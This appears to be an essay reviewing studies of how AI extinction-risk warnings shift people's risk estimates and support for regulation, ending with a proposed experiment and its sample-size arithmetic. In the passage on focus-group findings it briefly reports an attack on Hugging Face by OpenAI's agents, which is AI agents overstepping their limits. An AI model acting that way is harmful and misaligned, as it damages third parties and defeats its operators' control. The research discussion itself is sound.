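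Risk estimates and priorities both shifted after a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI would threaten human extinction, and a moderator put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers before and after the talk. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who strongly agreed that reducing it should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

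Of the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The two groups had started with similar estimates, so these experts were not sceptics defending an opposing view against a dissenter.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, best matches the audience we are interested in. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

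Field found a slight trend towards concern, too weak to distinguish from chance. He suggests that the experts have coherent worldviews that are hard to shift. That may be true, but only 87 of them reached the questions after the reading. If the four texts had equal numbers of readers, each had about 22. A simple comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.84 standard deviations or more, although asking the same people twice would make smaller differences detectable. Field also didn't ask about regulation, so even if the focal attitude resisted change, the study can't show whether a related one moved.

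Other experiments measured whether messages make people act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a randomised trial by the research group Social Change Lab in March 2026, in which 3,467 British participants read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100 and human extinction scored 14, the lowest score. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and likewise argue for messages about harms closer to people's daily lives, such as job losses.

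These results suggest that extinction is a poor subject for a campaign, but reading about it may still change views on regulation, because people can support a rule without doing anything to bring it about. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the funding proposal for Social Change Lab's research, similarly describes a "mobilization gap" between concern and participation. More than a quarter of the participants in the trial signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post doesn't break this down by the harm they had read about.

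In a study of a different AI issue, beliefs and policy views changed together. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of government subsidies for adopting AI. We would expect this result if people base their policy views on their beliefs, so leniency isn't needed to explain it.

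### Support for regulation that doesn't depend on extinction

Many people favour regulating AI without expecting it to kill everyone. An October 2025 Gallup poll, which the LessWrong post cites, found that 80% of Americans want rules for AI safety and data security even if they slow AI development. The post also reports that 89% of Britons want an independent regulator with real enforcement powers. *UK Compass*, which draws on a survey of 2,774 British adults, finds overwhelming support for more active regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier surveys and describes broad support for regulation among experts too.

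People have many reasons besides extinction risk to want AI regulated, such as privacy, jobs and children's safety. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* notes that people who reject part of the 2023 extinction statement might still support action to reduce risk from AI. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, some people unaware of the extinction argument also supported far-reaching measures such as a government-mandated pause. But its author doubts that most people would back regulation aimed specifically at extinction.

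A poll that finds strong support for regulation and low estimates of extinction risk doesn't show that a warning caused the difference, because the support may have existed before anyone heard the warning. High initial support also leaves little room for an increase. If 80% of a group already favours regulation, a message that persuades a quarter of the rest raises the total by only 5 points.

Real incidents could also raise support for regulation while warnings are circulating. The consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in which liberal and conservative Americans rated messages moment by moment. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants in July supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The script cited the worries of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry. Liberals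 found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious concludes that the story made catastrophic risks seem plausible. This may be right, but the consultancy had changed other parts of the script too, and focus groups can't reliably measure an effect. The script also presented the policies, so any rise in support for them would be direct influence.

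If incidents matter this much, a researcher who measured opinion in June 2026 and again in September could easily credit a warning with a change that the news caused. An incident might also make people want regulation because it shows them that companies can't control their current systems, even if they think extinction is no more likely than before.

People may also trust an engineer to know how carelessly a company behaves but not to predict whether humanity will survive. When Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, a reader could have dismissed his forecast and still concluded that both companies needed supervision. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) treats perceived risk and trust as separate influences on support for regulation, and distinguishes trust in government, companies and AI systems. A warning might change any of these without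 changing someone's estimate of extinction risk.

### How a 1% estimate can be enough

People may also become more cautious without changing their estimate of the risk. *Big bang, low bar* applies to AI the idea that a risk deserves serious attention at a lower probability when the possible harm is very large. Whether to support a rule depends on how bad the disaster would be and how much the rule would help and cost, as well as how likely the disaster is.

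Let *p* be the chance of disaster, *r* the share of that chance a rule would remove, *H* the harm the disaster would do, and *C* the cost of the rule. The rule's expected benefit is *p × r × H*, so the rule is worth having when *p* is greater than *C / (r × H)*, the break-even probability.

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of disaster at 1%. She thinks a disaster would cause 1,000 units of harm, and that a licensing rule would remove a quarter of the risk but cost 5 units. The rule's expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.25 × 1,000, or 2.5 units, which is less than its cost, so she opposes it. In each of the other rows below, she changes her mind about one thing but still puts the chance of disaster at 1%. The figures are invented.

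| What she now believes | Expected benefit | Cost | Break-even probability | Her view of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her original beliefs | 2.5 | 5 | 2% | Against |
| The harm would be 4,000 units | 10 | 5 | 0.5% | In favour |
| The rule would cost only 2 units | 2.5 | 2 | 0.8% | In favour |
| The rule would remove 60% of the risk | 6 | 5 | 0.83% | In favour |

She might raise her estimate of the harm because she had thought only about people alive today and now considers the generations who would never exist. She might lower her estimate of the cost after learning that the rule would apply to a few very large systems and not to her own work. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that sensible regulation could reduce the worst risks without eliminating them, so *r* is plausibly between 0 and 1. However, *r* could be negative if a rule pushed development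 into countries with weaker safeguards.

A warning that doesn't mention regulation gives her no information about the drawbacks of a rule, but it could still change how bad she thinks the disaster would be. This would produce the same pattern the leniency contract predicts. But she could explain her reasons if asked, whereas Alvaro and Crano think people may not notice why a related attitude has changed. Experimenters should therefore ask how severe the harm would be separately from how likely it is, as Hoes and Gilardi did.

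### When a warning reduces support for regulation

Warnings can also make people more suspicious of regulation. A researcher at a small company may hear an executive predict disaster and conclude that the executive wants licensing rules that only large companies can afford. She could then become more hostile to those rules without changing her estimate of the risk.

A commentary in Flux suggests that the people who build and profit from AI are leading the call to focus on existential risk partly because calling attention to a hypothetical threat requires less sacrifice than dealing with the harms AI already does. Someone who accepts this might oppose rules that AI companies have proposed but support rules that constrain those companies. *UK AI Compass*, a summary of the same British survey, reports that people are wary of letting a handful of Silicon Valley companies shape the country's future.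 This wariness could lead them to support or oppose a rule, depending on who they think wrote it.

Support also depends on how a policy is worded. Conservatives in the Engagious groups distrusted bureaucracy and were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China unconstrained, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement. A single survey question about "regulation" could miss a rise in support for one measure and a fall in support for another.

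A frightening message may also make people feel powerless. The LessWrong post suggests that a story in which everyone dies leaves nobody to rescue. Someone who comes to believe that disaster is unavoidable takes the risk more seriously but may see no point in regulation. In terms of the example above, her estimate of *p* rises, but her estimate of *r* falls towards zero.

### An experiment that could decide

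A good test would use machine learning researchers who firmly believe the risk is low. The experimenters would record their risk estimates and policy views a few weeks in advance, along with how strongly they hold them and how threatening they would find it if their field took the risk seriously. They would then randomly assign each participant to one of four groups:

- **In-group minority:** participants read a warning and learn that a small share of machine learning researchers hold this view.
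- **Majority:** participants read the same warning and learn that most machine learning researchers hold this view.
- **Out-group minority:** participants read the same warning and learn that it comes from a small share of people in another profession.
- **No message:** participants only answer the questions.

The warning should give strong arguments that the risk is real without mentioning laws, governments, companies' duties or the pace of research. Before the experiment, a separate group of people should read it and say what they think its writer wants. If many answer "regulation", the warning should be rewritten. After the experiment, participants should say how common they think the view that the risk is real is. Since many researchers in the AI Impacts survey already take the risk seriously, some participants may not believe that only a small minority does.

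Another sample of researchers should rate a wide range of attitudes so the experimenters can map how they are linked. Field's network of correlations is a useful start. It links, for example, beliefs about catastrophic risk to views on how soon to build AI that outperforms the best human scientists. But it has no items on regulation, and with 111 people, the true value behind a measured correlation of 0.25 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.42. The experimenters should use a larger sample and publish their predictions in advance.

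Some of the policies should be relevant to extinction, such as licences for the largest AI systems. Others, perhaps labels on AI-generated images, should be linked to the risk estimate on the map but do nothing to prevent extinction. If the leniency contract is right, the in-group minority should also raise support for the labels, an effect that precaution gives no reason to expect.

The question about risk needs careful wording too, because people's estimates depend on what they expect governments to do. Suppose a participant puts the risk at 10% without regulation and 4% with it, and thinks there is a one-in-three chance of regulation. Her overall estimate is 8%. After the warning, she raises her estimates to 14% and 5%, but now thinks there is a two-in-three chance of regulation. Her overall estimate is still 8%, even though she now thinks the risk is higher both with and without regulation.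 The Harvard survey avoided this problem by asking people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. However, its lowest answer was "under 5%", which would hide a change from 1% to 4%. A better question would keep the assumption and let people enter any percentage, including fractions.

Right after reading, participants should list their thoughts, and coders who don't know which group each participant was in should count the objections. Field instead asked what readers found most implausible or problematic. One replied that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". That question is useful for collecting objections, but it prompts people to counterargue, so it can't show how much they would counterargue on their own. Participants should answer the risk and policy questions again about four weeks later.

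The four groups would need nearly 1,600 people in total, or about 390 each, to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tests personalised AI scenarios about policy risks, had a consistent target of 300 people per group to detect a difference of 0.23.

Finding enough sceptical researchers would be difficult. If a quarter of the 1,580 respondents that AI Impacts analysed put the risk at 1% or less, that is about 395 sceptics, enough for only one of the four groups. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers would reduce the number needed to about 200 per group, if those answers correlate at 0.7 with the later ones. If 30% of participants dropped out before the follow-up, the experiment would have to start with about 1,140 sceptics. At a 10% response rate, with a quarter of respondents eligible, recruiting them would take roughly 46,000 invitations,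 more than twice as many as AI Impacts sent. The experimenters would probably need to pay participants.

The table shows what each explanation predicts, compared with the group that gets no message unless it says otherwise.

| Explanation | Estimate of extinction risk | Support for unmentioned policies | Distinguishing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency contract | Little change at first; may rise later | Rises most for closely linked policies | Only the in-group minority has this effect, and people who counterargue least change most |
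| Support was already high | No difference | No difference | The no-message group is just as supportive |
| Real incidents | No difference, though all groups may rise | No difference, though all groups may rise | The no-message group also changes by the follow-up |
| Trust in the speaker | Rises if people trust the speaker's forecasts | Rises | Change depends on trust, whichever group the speaker belongs to |
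| Precaution | Little change | Rises only for policies that would reduce the danger | Ratings of severity rise, and any credible source can have this effect |
| A small change in the estimate | Rises slightly | Rises | The change appears when people can enter small percentages |
| Suspicion of large companies | Little change | Falls for rules that seem to favour those companies | Support may rise for rules that constrain them |

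Trust would be the hardest explanation to separate from leniency, because people often trust members of their own group more. The experimenters could compare participants who trust the sources equally, but people who trust an outsider as much as a colleague may be unusual in other ways. It would be better to borrow the idea of the father's vote and add a second in-group minority condition, in which participants learn that the dissenters will probably win a vote on their professional association's official position on extinction risk. Participants would have no obvious reason to trust these dissenters less, but the leniency contract predicts that they would argue back more and that their support for the unmentioned policies would rise less.
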